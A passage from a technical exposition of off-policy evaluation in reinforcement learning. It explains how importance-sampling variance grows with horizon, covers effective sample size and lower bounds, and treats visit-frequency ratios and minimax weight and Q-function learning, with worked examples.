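In the ten-decision example with constant candidates, adding the test function $f = 1$ (the difference between the constants 1 and 0) requires the unweighted average Bellman error in the logs to be near zero. The only constant that makes this error exactly zero is the behaviour policy's value, 3.26, whereas the constant that satisfies the trajectory ratio's condition is the target policy's value, 5.21. No constant satisfies both conditions, so weak realisability fails even though the correct answer is among the candidates.

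With the same settings and two test functions, $\rho$ is 10.7. Leaving sampling noise aside, with 100,000 trajectories the $f = 1$ constraint allows constants from 2.6 to 3.9, and the trajectory-ratio constraint allows constants from 2.8 upwards. The reported interval is therefore 2.8 to 3.9, which looks informative but excludes the true value of 5.21. With a million trajectories, the constraints allow 3.0 to 3.5 and 4.5 to 5.9 respectively, so no constant satisfies both. An analyst can at least infer from this empty set that the assumptions are wrong, but can't infer it from the smaller log's interval.

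A richer class that contains the true Q-function would remove the conflict, since that function satisfies every constraint. But assuming that a class contains it is a strong assumption about an unknown process, and importance sampling lets an analyst avoid such assumptions. Jiang and Li argue that strong assumptions are easier to accept when training a policy than when evaluating one, because each assumption makes the evaluation less credible. An analyst who wants to avoid them can compute the interval from the trajectory ratio alone and compare it with the interval from the union. If the union's interval is empty, or is much narrower and lies near one edge of the trajectory-ratio interval, the additional constraints may be excluding the policy's true value.

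## How the variance of a product of ratios grows with the number of steps

After ten decisions in the running example, the trajectory ratio has a mean square of 21.6, and the width of the value interval grows with the square root of the mean square. Many logs contain many more decisions. A participant in the first HeartSteps trial, for example, could face 210.

### The second moment

For a single decision, the mean square of the one-step ratio under the behaviour policy is

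$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2] = \sum_a b(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\right)^2 = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{b(a)} = 1 + \chi^2.$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the target policy from the behaviour policy. Because the ratio has mean 1, $\chi^2$ is also the ratio's variance, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. In the running example it is 0.36.

If the one-step ratios are independent and have the same distribution, the mean of their squared product is the product of their mean squares. With $W = w_0 w_1 \cdots w_{H-1}$,

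$$\mathbb{E}_b[W^2] = (1+\chi^2)^H, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_b(W) = (1+\chi^2)^H - 1.$$

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, call this the horizon amplification of variance. The running example meets the assumption exactly, since each policy uses the same action probabilities in every state.

| Decisions, $H$ | Mean of $W$ | Mean square of $W$ | Median of $W$ | Trajectories with $W$ above 1 |
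|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 21.6 | 0.11 | 17% |
| 20 | 1 | 469 | 0.012 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 4.75 million | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1 | $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.04% |

The mean square grows tenfold about every seven and a half decisions. A bound that uses only the largest one-step ratio, $w_{\max}$, grows faster. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, give a simple bound of this kind that grows with $w_{\max}^{2H}$. For 50 decisions, that factor is $1.6^{100}$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$, while the true mean square is 4.75 million.

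In most problems the policies differ more in some states than in others, so the ratios are neither independent nor identically distributed. The mean square of their product then lies between $(1+\chi^2_{\min})^H$ and $(1+\chi^2_{\max})^H$, where $\chi^2_{\min}$ and $\chi^2_{\max}$ are the values of $\chi^2$ in the states where the policies differ least and most. This follows from conditioning on everything before the last decision, bounding the conditional mean of the last squared ratio, and repeating the argument for each earlier decision.

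An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can compute the mean square exactly. Rawat does so with the matrix

$$K(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^2}{b(a \mid s)}\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Applying this matrix $H$ times to the distribution of first states and summing the entries gives $\mathbb{E}_b[W^2]$. The row for each state sums to one plus the chi-squared divergence in that state. Rawat's example has five levels of family functioning. The behaviour policy sends a counsellor with probability 0.6 to the families in greatest need, falling to 0.2 for those in least need. The target policy does so with probability 0.9 at the two neediest levels and 0.1 at the others. The row sums range from 1.06 to 1.64, and the variance eventually grows by a factor of 1.43 per step.

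A decision at which the policies agree contributes a factor of 1, so the exponent is the number of decisions at which they disagree. Bossens and Thomas also drop the ratios from states where the choice of action hardly affects later rewards. The dropped product has mean 1, so leaving it out introduces a bias equal to its covariance with the rest of the weighted return. If only ten of the 50 decisions in the running example mattered, dropping the ratios for the other 40 would reduce the mean square from 4.75 million to 21.6. The analyst must first identify the negligible states, either by estimating that covariance or by fitting a model and comparing Q-values across actions. Mistakes in this step bias the estimate.

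### Why most trajectories have almost no weight

The median in the table falls towards zero as $H$ grows because a typical trajectory contains each of the two actions half the time, which gives a product of $(1.6 \times 0.4)^{H/2} = 0.8^H$. The mean stays at 1 because a few trajectories have very large weights.

With 50 decisions, 58 per cent of the mean weight comes from trajectories that take the first action at least 40 times. The target policy produces such trajectories more than half the time, but the behaviour policy produces one in about 84,000. A log of 10,000 trajectories therefore has an 89 per cent chance of containing none. The mean weight across logs without them is only 0.42. From these logs, ordinary importance sampling estimates on average at most 42 per cent of the largest possible value, although the target policy earns 80 per cent of it. The method is unbiased only because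 the remaining logs give estimates that are far too high.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version in their Theorem 3. Suppose the states under the behaviour policy settle into a long-run distribution, and let $c$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target policy from the behaviour policy in those states, $\mathbb{E}_b[\log(b/\pi)]$. Then, with probability one,

$$W^{1/H} \to e^{-c} \quad \text{as } H \to \infty.$$

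In the running example, $e^{-c}$ is 0.8. As a corollary, the importance-sampling estimate from a single trajectory converges to zero as the horizon grows, even though its mean equals the target policy's value at every horizon.

### Effective sample size

Analysts usually summarise the loss of information by the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum_i W_i)^2 / \sum_i W_i^2$. Suppose the trajectories' returns $G_i$ are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ whatever their weights. Given the weights, the self-normalised estimate $\sum_i W_i G_i / \sum_i W_i$ then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i W_i^2 / (\sum_i W_i)^2$, the same as an ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ returns. The effective sample size is $n$ when the weights are equal and 1 when one trajectory has all the weight.

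In a very large log, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $n/\mathbb{E}_b[W^2]$, or $n/(1+\chi^2)^H$ for independent steps. In the running example, a million trajectories of ten decisions have an effective sample size of about 46,000. For 50 decisions, the same calculation gives 0.2. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews the matching guarantee that self-normalised estimates of bounded quantities are accurate when the sample is much larger than the mean square of the weights. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a converse, that accuracy over a suitably wide class of functions requires a sample about as large as the chi-squared divergence.

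The $n_{\text{eff}}$ computed from a log can be much larger than this, because it never falls below 1 and reflects only the weights in the log. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example. The data come from $N$ equally likely outcomes, while the target distribution puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The ratio is 1/2 at every outcome except the heavy one. A sample much smaller than $N$ will probably miss that outcome, in which case all the observed weights are equal and $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$, even though the sample is missing just over half of the target distribution.

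A high effective sample size is thus only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, although a low one is good evidence of a problem. In this example, the average weight reveals the problem because it is 0.5 and should be 1. An analyst who knows the behaviour probabilities can make the same check on any log.

### Estimating the variance from the log

The variance itself can be hard to estimate from data. In Rawat's family-visiting example, the exact variance of the trajectory ratio is 2.8 at four steps, 14.4 at eight, 256 at 16, about 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. When Rawat estimated it from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate for 64 steps came out below the estimate for 32, even though the true variance can't fall as steps are added.

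In the running example with 50 decisions, about two-thirds of the mean square comes from trajectories that take the first action at least 47 times, which the behaviour policy produces about once in 54 billion runs. A log of 100,000 trajectories has a three-in-four chance of containing none that take the first action more than 40 times. Trajectories that take it 40 times or fewer contribute about 2,700 to the mean square of 4.75 million, so the usual variance estimate will typically be too small by a factor of more than a thousand.

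Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is a general defect of the usual stopping rule, which declares an estimate accurate once its estimated variance is small. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance falls below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$. The same size works for every pair of distributions, however far apart, and for every quantity whose mean square under the target distribution is at most 1. Their upper bound on that size is about $2 \times 10^{303}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the theorem matters as a point of principle. Their more practical numerical example corresponds to 100 two-action decisions, with a behaviour probability of 0.5 and a target probability of 0.7 for the first action, and the quantity to estimate is the constant 1. As the sample grows to a million, the estimated standard deviation stays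 fairly small and misrepresents the actual error.

They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and requiring that average to be below a threshold such as 0.01. They point out that this test also fails on the example with one heavy outcome, but they expect it to work in many natural problems. Another difficulty is that a fixed log gives an analyst only one draw of the share.

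The regularisation term in Zanette and Wainwright's confidence set protects their interval from this error. With 50 decisions, $W_{\max}$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$. With $n = 10^6$ trajectories and $\lambda = 10/n$, the term $\lambda W_{\max}^2$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$, whatever weights the log contains. The interval is then valid but uninformative, because it includes every possible value.

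### How many trajectories are enough

The variance is a questionable guide to how large a sample is needed. In the running example with 50 decisions, the trajectories that take the first action at least 47 times account for two-thirds of the mean square but only 0.6 per cent of the mean, so missing all of them would hardly change a typical estimate.

Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore measure accuracy by the average absolute error. Let

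$$L = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log W]$$

be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two trajectory distributions, averaged under the target policy. Their Theorem 1.1 gives two bounds. If $n = e^{L+t}$ for some $t \ge 0$, the estimate of the mean of a function $f$ has an average absolute error of at most

$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr{}_\pi(\log W > L + t/2)}\right),$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ under the target policy. If $n = e^{L-t}$, the average weight reaches $1-\delta$ with probability at most

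$$e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr_\pi(\log W \le L - t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

When $\log W$ stays close to its mean, a sample much larger than $e^L$ is enough, but one much smaller is not. The proof that a small sample fails uses the worst case, the constant function 1, whose estimate is the average weight. This supports the check on the average weight described above, because a logged dataset much smaller than $e^L$ will usually have an average weight well under 1.

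Chatterjee and Diaconis apply the theorem to two binomial distributions. This covers the running example because its weights depend only on how many times the first action is chosen. The divergence per decision is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 = 0.193$, while the log of the mean square grows by $\ln 1.36 = 0.307$ per decision. For 50 decisions, the threshold $e^L$ is about 15,000 trajectories and the mean square is 4.75 million. For 100 decisions, they are 230 million and $2.3 \times 10^{13}$. Using the variance would greatly overstate how many trajectories are needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

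The threshold is also very imprecise. For 50 decisions, the standard deviation of $\log W$ under the target policy is 3.9, so one standard deviation either way runs from about 300 trajectories to 770,000. The theorem's error bound is also too loose to be useful at this scale. With 475 million trajectories, the variance guarantees an average error in the mean weight of at most 0.1, while the bound in Theorem 1.1 is about 0.7. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to get the best error bounds. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the first term of the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, while the error of an estimate with finite variance shrinks with the square root.

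*Beyond exponential tilting* also restates that $e^L$ is never more than the mean square of the weights, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. The divergence can be finite when the variance is infinite, as happens when trajectories have no fixed end.

### Trajectories that stop at random

*Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) replaces an infinite discounted process with runs that stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, which avoids the error from truncating trajectories. The stopping probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel from the trajectory ratio.

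The product for a run that stops at step $t$ has $t+1$ factors. For independent steps with $m = 1+\chi^2$, averaging over the stopping step gives

$$\mathbb{E}_b[W^2] = \sum_{t \ge 0} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t m^{t+1} = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,m}{1-\gamma m} \quad\text{if } \gamma m < 1.$$

If $\gamma m \ge 1$, the sum is infinite. Each further step multiplies the probability of survival by $\gamma$ and the mean square by $m$, so the product of the two does not shrink.

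In the running example $\gamma m = 0.9 \times 1.36 = 1.22$, so the second moment is infinite unless the analyst cuts the trajectories at some horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second moment is finite without a cutoff only if $\chi^2$ is below $1/0.99 - 1 \approx 0.0101$. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, this means the target policy can choose its preferred action at most about 55 per cent of the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that maximum rises to two-thirds. When $\chi^2$ is below its limit, the second moment is often modest. For example, it is about 2 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi^2 = 0.005$, which is about half the limit.

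The estimate can still converge when the second moment is infinite. In the running example without a fixed end, the target policy's runs last ten steps on average, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence $L$ is $10 \times 0.193 = 1.93$ and $e^L$ is about 7. But $\log W$ has a standard deviation of 2.5, which is larger than its mean, so Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem gives no sharp threshold. The error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and standard errors computed from the logged data no longer have their usual meaning.

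When actions are continuous, a single step can make the variance infinite. Paczolay and colleagues give the example of two normal distributions with the same mean, where the variance of the ratio is infinite whenever the target policy's standard deviation is at least $\sqrt{2}$ times the behaviour policy's. A dosing rule with a standard deviation about 40 per cent larger than that of past practice would be close to this limit.

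### Per-decision and visit-frequency weights

If rewards do not shrink over time, the squared term at step $t$ of the per-decision estimate has a mean of order $\gamma^{2t}(1+\chi^2)^{t+1}$, because the discount is squared along with the reward. The variance over an infinite horizon is therefore finite if $\gamma^2(1+\chi^2) < 1$. This condition is weaker than the one for a randomly stopped record, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it doubles the permitted divergence $\chi^2$ to about 0.02. The running example still fails it, since $0.81 \times 1.36 = 1.10$.

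Liu and colleagues compare ordinary importance sampling, which they call crude, with the per-decision estimate and with one that weights the reward at step $t$ by the visit-frequency ratio for that step, $d_t^\pi(s_t,a_t)/d_t^b(s_t,a_t)$, where $d_t^\pi$ and $d_t^b$ are the probabilities that the two policies reach the pair at step $t$. They assume for this comparison that the analyst knows this ratio exactly; learning it from data is a separate problem. The three are closely related, because

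$$\mathbb{E}_b[w_0 \cdots w_t \mid s_t, a_t] = \frac{d_t^\pi(s_t,a_t)}{d_t^b(s_t,a_t)}.$$

The visit-frequency ratio is what remains of the product after averaging over all the histories that lead to the same pair.

Their Theorems 4 to 6 concern long horizons, with rewards between 0 and 1. In Theorem 4, the variance of the crude estimate from one trajectory is at least

$$\frac{(V^\pi)^2}{4}\, e^{\kappa H} - (V^\pi)^2$$

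once $H$ is large enough. The rate $\kappa$ is positive and depends on the divergence $c$ and on how quickly the process forgets its past. The theorem assumes bounded log-ratios and a process that settles down at a geometric rate. Its proof makes precise the point about rare heavy trajectories. If the estimate exceeds half its mean only with probability $p$, then at least half of the mean must come from that event, and this forces the mean square to be at least $(V^\pi)^2/4p$. A concentration inequality shows that $p$ is exponentially small. The matching upper bound is $H^2(1+\chi^2_{\max})^H - (V^\pi)^2$.

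Theorem 5 gives similar bounds for the per-decision estimate, with the discounting inside the sum. The variance still grows exponentially if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and the target policy's rewards do not fade. It grows at most on the order of $H^2$ if $\gamma$ times the largest one-step ratio is at most 1, which would require $\gamma \le 0.625$ in the running example.

With exact visit-frequency ratios, growth of order $H^2$ needs only bounded ratios and a regularity condition on the state distributions. This follows from Theorem 6, whose printed bound is

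$$H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left(\mathbb{E}_b\left[\left(\frac{d_t^\pi}{d_t^b}\right)^2\right] - 1\right).$$

The subtraction of 1 appears to be a mistake. If the two policies are the same, every ratio is 1 and the bound is zero, but the returns still vary. One of Liu and colleagues' two-step examples has a variance of 0.52, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.16. Replacing the bracket with the mean square alone, and $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma^{2t}$, gives a bound that follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the conclusion about order $H^2$ still holds.

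In Rawat's family-visiting example, the variance of the trajectory ratio rises from 2.8 at four steps to 5.8 billion at 64, while the variance of the ratio of state frequencies rises only from 0.13 to 6.28.

### When the usual ranking reverses

Over short horizons the ranking can go the other way. Liu and colleagues construct three problems with two steps, two actions and no discounting, in which the behaviour policy chooses at random. In one of them the target policy takes the first action with probability 0.6 at both steps, only the second action earns a reward of 1, and the state after the first step is the same whatever the action. The value is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, and the four possible trajectories are equally likely in the log:

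| Actions | Crude | Per-decision | Visit-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First, second | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Second, first | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second, second | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.6 |
| Variance | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

In one of the three problems, the crude estimate has the smallest variance and the visit-frequency estimate has the largest, although the visit-frequency ratios are exact. In another, the variances are 0.12 for the crude estimate, 0.20 for visit-frequency and 0.24 for per-decision. In the third, they are 0.45 for per-decision, 0.52 for visit-frequency and 0.54 for crude.

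Covariances between the steps explain the reversal. Averaging out part of a weight can never increase the variance of a single weighted reward, but the estimate is a sum of weighted rewards, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_0 + X_1) = \mathrm{Var}(X_0) + \mathrm{Var}(X_1) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_0, X_1).$$

In the problem with the full reversal, the separate variances add up to 0.3456 for the crude estimate, 0.3328 for the per-decision one and 0.32 for the visit-frequency one, which is the expected order. The covariance terms are $-0.1152$, $-0.064$ and 0. A trajectory that collects both rewards gets a low full product because the target policy gives the rewarded action a low probability, and this keeps the trajectory's weighted return from being too far above the rest. Removing factors from the weights also removes that correction.

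The per-decision estimate is guaranteed to have a variance no higher than the crude one's if the product of ratios is positively correlated with the weighted rewards. This is usually true when the target policy is good, because a good policy favours trajectories with high rewards. In the running example, two steps without discounting give variances of 4.2 for the crude estimate, 2.5 for the per-decision one and 1.3 for the visit-frequency one. The per-decision estimate is more likely to have a higher variance than the crude one when the target policy is worse than the behaviour policy, and an analyst screening candidate policies may well encounter such policies.

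Even with exact visit-frequency ratios, the variance can still grow as $H^2$. Liu and colleagues show this with a process in which the first action determines which of two chains the run follows, and later actions have no effect. Each step earns a reward of 1 on one chain and 0 on the other. The behaviour policy chooses the chain at random, while the target policy always takes the rewarding one. The ratio is 2 at every step of the rewarding chain and 0 on the other, so the estimate from one trajectory is either $2H$ or 0, with a variance of $H^2$. This growth is mild because the value itself is $H$, so 10,000 trajectories reduce the standard error to one per cent of the value at any horizon.

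### Lower bounds for unbiased estimators

Jiang and Li show that, for a class of problems called discrete tree MDPs, no unbiased estimator can avoid the exponential growth without new assumptions. The state in these problems is the entire history of observations and actions, so only one trajectory leads to each state. Jiang and Li also assume that observations and actions are discrete, that there is no discounting and that the only reward comes at the end. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) uses discrete tree MDPs for a similar bound on estimates of how the value changes with the policy's parameters.

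Let $V(s_t)$ be the expected final reward from state $s_t$ under the target policy, with $s_H$ including the final outcome. Theorem 2 of Jiang and Li says that any unbiased estimator has a variance, per logged trajectory, of at least

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{E}_b\left[(w_0 \cdots w_{t-1})^2\, \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}\big)\right],$$

where the empty product at $t=0$ is 1 and the variance there is that of the first state's value.

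The bound comes from counting how often the log can inform the analyst about each part of the tree. A history $h$ followed by action $a$ occurs in a fraction $P_b(h,a)$ of the log, so the variance in estimating what happens next is inversely proportional to $P_b(h,a)$. Errors there affect the value in proportion to $P_\pi(h,a)$, the probability that the target policy reaches the same point. The contribution to the variance is therefore

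$$\frac{P_\pi(h,a)^2}{P_b(h,a)}\, \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s') \mid h,a\big).$$

$P_\pi(h,a)/P_b(h,a)$ is the product of the one-step ratios, so summing the contributions gives the theorem. The doubly robust estimate attains the bound when its Q-function is exact.

Only randomness in the environment contributes to the bound. In a deterministic process with a known first state, the bound is zero, so the product of ratios alone does not make evaluation impossible. But suppose the action probabilities of the running example apply to a treatment of 50 decisions that ends in success or failure, each with probability one half regardless of what happened before. The last term of the bound alone is then $0.25 \times 1.36^{50}$, or about 1.2 million. With a million trajectories, the standard error would be at least 1.09, although the value must lie between 0 and 1.

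An analyst who knew that the actions made no difference could average the outcomes and get a variance of 0.25, but that estimate would be biased in other tree MDPs. The theorem covers only estimators that are unbiased throughout the class, so it doesn't apply to self-normalised importance sampling or a fitted model, which both accept some bias. Accepting bias isn't enough by itself to avoid exponential variance, because, as Bossens and Thomas note, the variance of the self-normalised estimate vanishes as the log grows but remains exponential in the horizon.

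*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) gives finite-sample results for a single decision with a finite set of actions and no state, and these results cover biased estimators as well. The paper compares importance sampling with a regression estimate, which takes the average logged reward for each action and weights these averages by the target policy's probabilities. The regression estimate is less sensitive to the size of the ratios than importance sampling is. Its worst-case error is within a factor of the best possible, up to constants, where the factor is the smaller of the squared number of actions and the largest inverse reward variance. In the running example with a single decision and deterministic rewards, the regression estimate is exact once the log contains both actions, while importance sampling still has a variance of 0.64 per record.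 The result does not avoid the tree bound for long trajectories, because treating each sequence of 50 choices as one action would create about $10^{15}$ actions, and the log would contain almost none of them.

Jiang and Li also consider problems in which different histories of the same length can lead to the same state. The counting argument then applies to states instead of histories, and the squared visit-frequency ratio replaces the squared product. If the treatment of 50 decisions has a single recorded state before each choice, the last term falls from about 1.2 million to $0.25 \times 1.36 = 0.34$. The whole improvement depends on the assumption that nothing else in the patient's history affects the outcome.

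## Replacing the product with a ratio of visit frequencies

A product of one-step ratios depends on every action taken on the way to a state, even if those actions no longer affect what happens next. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid this by applying importance sampling to single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. They weight each logged reward by the visit-frequency ratio $w_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, which gives

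$$V^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w_\pi(s,a)\, r\right].$$

The motivating example is a set of states arranged in a circle, with one action for each direction. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. In the long run, both policies visit every state equally often, so only the choice of action needs correcting. If each policy moves in its usual direction with probability 0.8, the one-step ratio is 4 or 0.25, with a mean square of 3.25. The product over 50 moves has a mean square of about $4 \times 10^{25}$, while the mean square of the visit-frequency ratio is 3.25 for any number of moves.

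### Averaging over histories

At a given step, the visit-frequency ratio for a state-action pair is the average of the product of one-step ratios, $W$, over the histories that lead to that pair. For a log with one randomly drawn record per trajectory, the average also runs over the step of the record, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[W \mid s,a] = w_\pi(s,a)$. Averaging can't increase a mean square, so $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w_\pi^2] \le \mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]$.

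The difference can be large even when actions do affect the state. Take the running example's action probabilities and $\gamma = 0.9$, but suppose that a patient can be well or ill. Every run starts in the well state. The first action makes the patient well at the next step and the second makes the patient ill, whatever the current state. Each step in the well state earns a reward of 1. The target policy's visit frequency for the well state is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$, and the behaviour policy's is 0.55, so their values are 8.2 and 5.5. The visit-frequency ratios are:

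| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 2.39 | 0.60 |
| Ill | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Their mean square is 1.76, while that of the trajectory ratio is infinite, as it was in the running example without a cutoff.

### When the state omits relevant history

The Markov property allows the analyst to replace $W$ by its average. If the reward depends on the history only through the current state and action, then $W$ and $r$ are uncorrelated once $s$ and $a$ are known, so

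$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W r] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathbb{E}_\mu[W \mid s,a]\; r(s,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w_\pi(s,a)\, r].$$

If the recorded state omits something relevant, the two sides differ by the average covariance of $W$ and $r$ given the recorded pair.

For example, suppose a drug works at the second decision, giving a reward of 1, only if the patient also received it at the first. The recorded state contains the step number but not the earlier action. At each decision, the target policy gives the drug with probability 0.8, and the logging policy gives it with probability 0.5. The target policy's true mean reward at the second step is therefore $0.8^2 = 0.64$. In the log, half of the patients who receive the drug at the second step also had it at the first, so the visit-frequency estimate is $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and a larger log does not bring it closer to 0.64. The trajectory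 ratio gives the right answer on average, $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$, because it uses the earlier action.

Adding the earlier action to the state removes the bias but brings back the larger weight. In other cases the analyst can safely use a coarser state. Uehara and colleagues consider one that still determines rewards and the probabilities of moving between coarse states. If both policies also depend only on the coarse state, the ratio of visit frequencies for the coarse states gives the correct value. The choice of state therefore affects both bias and variance, and the analyst can't make it from the log's column headings alone.

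### Learning the ratio

The analyst has to learn the ratio without knowing the transition probabilities. The identity that links Bellman errors to the value provides a way to do this. Setting every reward to zero in that identity gives, for any bounded function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w_\pi(s,a)\big(f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\right] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_0,\pi)].$$

This is a flow equation, because every visit to a state either starts a run or follows an earlier state. In the well-or-ill example, let $f$ be 1 in the ill state and 0 in the well state. No run starts ill, so the weighted share of records in the ill state must equal 0.9 times the weighted share of records that lead to it. With the correct ratios, both sides equal 0.18, since $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. With the one-step ratio alone, they are 0.45 and 0.18, so the analyst can detect the error without knowing any transition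 probability. The one-step ratio also gives a value of 5.5 instead of the correct 8.2.

Imposing the equation separately at each next state would require the average weight of the pairs that lead there. Liu and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that a log rarely contains two different pairs with the same next state, so they use test functions to impose the equation on averages. Here the test functions resemble value functions, and the unknown is the ratio.

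One method learns the ratio of state frequencies and multiplies it by the known one-step ratio. Minimax weight learning, introduced by Uehara and colleagues, estimates the ratio for state-action pairs directly and does not need the behaviour probabilities. This is useful when people chose the logged actions by judgement, but the state must still contain whatever affected both their choices and the outcomes.

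For a candidate weight $w$, write the violation of the flow equation as

$$L(w,f) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_0,\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\right].$$

Minimax weight learning picks the weight whose largest violation over a class of functions is smallest. The reason for using value functions becomes clear when $f = Q^\pi$. By the Bellman equation, the mean of $Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ is then the mean reward. If $V_w = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w r]/(1-\gamma)$ is the estimate that $w$ gives, it follows that

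$$V^\pi - V_w = \frac{L(w,Q^\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

A weight therefore gives the right value if it satisfies the flow equation for $Q^\pi$. The analyst doesn't know $Q^\pi$, so the method uses a class of test functions that should contain it, or at least contain functions whose weighted average equals it. Uehara and colleagues show that the weight can be far from the true ratio. If $Q^\pi$ is the only test function, a constant weight equal to the target policy's value divided by the behaviour policy's gives the right value. In the well-or-ill example, this constant is $8.2/5.5 = 1.49$. It has little practical use, because an analyst who knew $Q^\pi$ would already know the value.

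With finitely many states and actions and an unrestricted class of weights, minimax weight learning achieves the smallest possible variance when the log is large. The version that learns only state frequencies does not achieve this, and it had larger errors in an experiment on a simulated taxi problem. Uehara and colleagues suggest that knowing the action probabilities could still help when data are scarce, but they leave that question open.

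### Ratios as test functions for a Q-function

Reversing the roles gives minimax Q-function learning, which searches for a Q-function and uses candidate ratios as the test functions. It chooses the $Q$ with the smallest worst-case weighted average Bellman error. If the true ratio is in the test class, or is a weighted average of functions in it, the error in the value is at most this worst-case error divided by $1-\gamma$. Zanette and Wainwright's confidence set uses the same averages, but keeps every Q-function that passes the tests instead of choosing one.

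A very rich test class causes a different problem. If it contains every function with a mean square of at most 1, the worst-case average becomes the root mean square of the Bellman error. An analyst can seldom estimate this from logs when the state space is large, which Uehara and colleagues attribute to the test class being too rich for the available sample.

The choice between learning weights and learning a Q-function sometimes makes no difference. When both classes consist of all linear combinations of the same features, the two methods give the same estimate as least-squares temporal-difference learning, an older method that solves a set of linear equations. With other classes the estimates can differ, and the analyst can combine a weight $w$ with a Q-function $q$ in a doubly robust estimate. With exact averages, its error is

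$$\widehat{V} - V^\pi = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(w - w_\pi)\,\mathcal{B}^\pi q\right].$$

If both parts are slightly wrong, the error depends on the product of their errors at the same pairs.

Uehara and colleagues compared four learned estimators on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Minimax Q-function learning did best overall. They caution that the methods need different kinds of function class, so the results are not fully comparable.

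### The effect on the interval's width

Proposition 1 of Zanette and Wainwright gives the off-policy cost coefficient when the test class contains the scaled ratio $w_\pi/w_{\pi,\max}$, where $w_{\pi,\max}$ is the largest visit-frequency ratio:

$$K \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w_\pi^2] + \lambda w_{\pi,\max}^2}{1+\lambda} \le \frac{w_{\pi,\max}(1+\lambda w_{\pi,\max})}{1+\lambda}.$$

The formula is the same as for the trajectory ratio, with $w_\pi$ in place of $W$. The bound is never worse, because neither the mean square nor the maximum of $w_\pi$ exceeds that of $W$. Covariances between steps can reverse this ranking, but they don't arise here because the log has one record per trajectory.

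In the ten-decision running example, the largest visit-frequency ratio is 1.6 and the mean square is 1.23, counting records in the final state, compared with 110 and 11.5 for the trajectory ratio. With 100,000 trajectories and the earlier settings, switching to the visit-frequency ratio lowers the bound on the width from 4.6 to 1.4, close to the 1.3 that data from the target policy would give. With 50 decisions, the bound is 2.3 out of a possible range of 9.9, whereas the trajectory ratio is uninformative at that length even with a million trajectories.

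These figures assume that the analyst knows the ratio. Here that is easy because the actions do not affect the state. In general, the analyst needs a class of candidate ratios, and the cost of searching among them is small. With 1,000 candidates, $\rho$ rises from 10 to about 17 and the interval becomes 30 per cent wider. The larger cost arises if the true ratio is not in the class. If the closest candidate is $\hat{w}$, a Q-function that passes its test can still have an average Bellman error under the target policy of up to

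$$\left|\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat{w}\, \mathcal{B}^\pi Q]\right| + \max_{s,a}\left|\mathcal{B}^\pi Q\right| \; \mathbb{E}_\mu\left|w_\pi - \hat{w}\right|.$$

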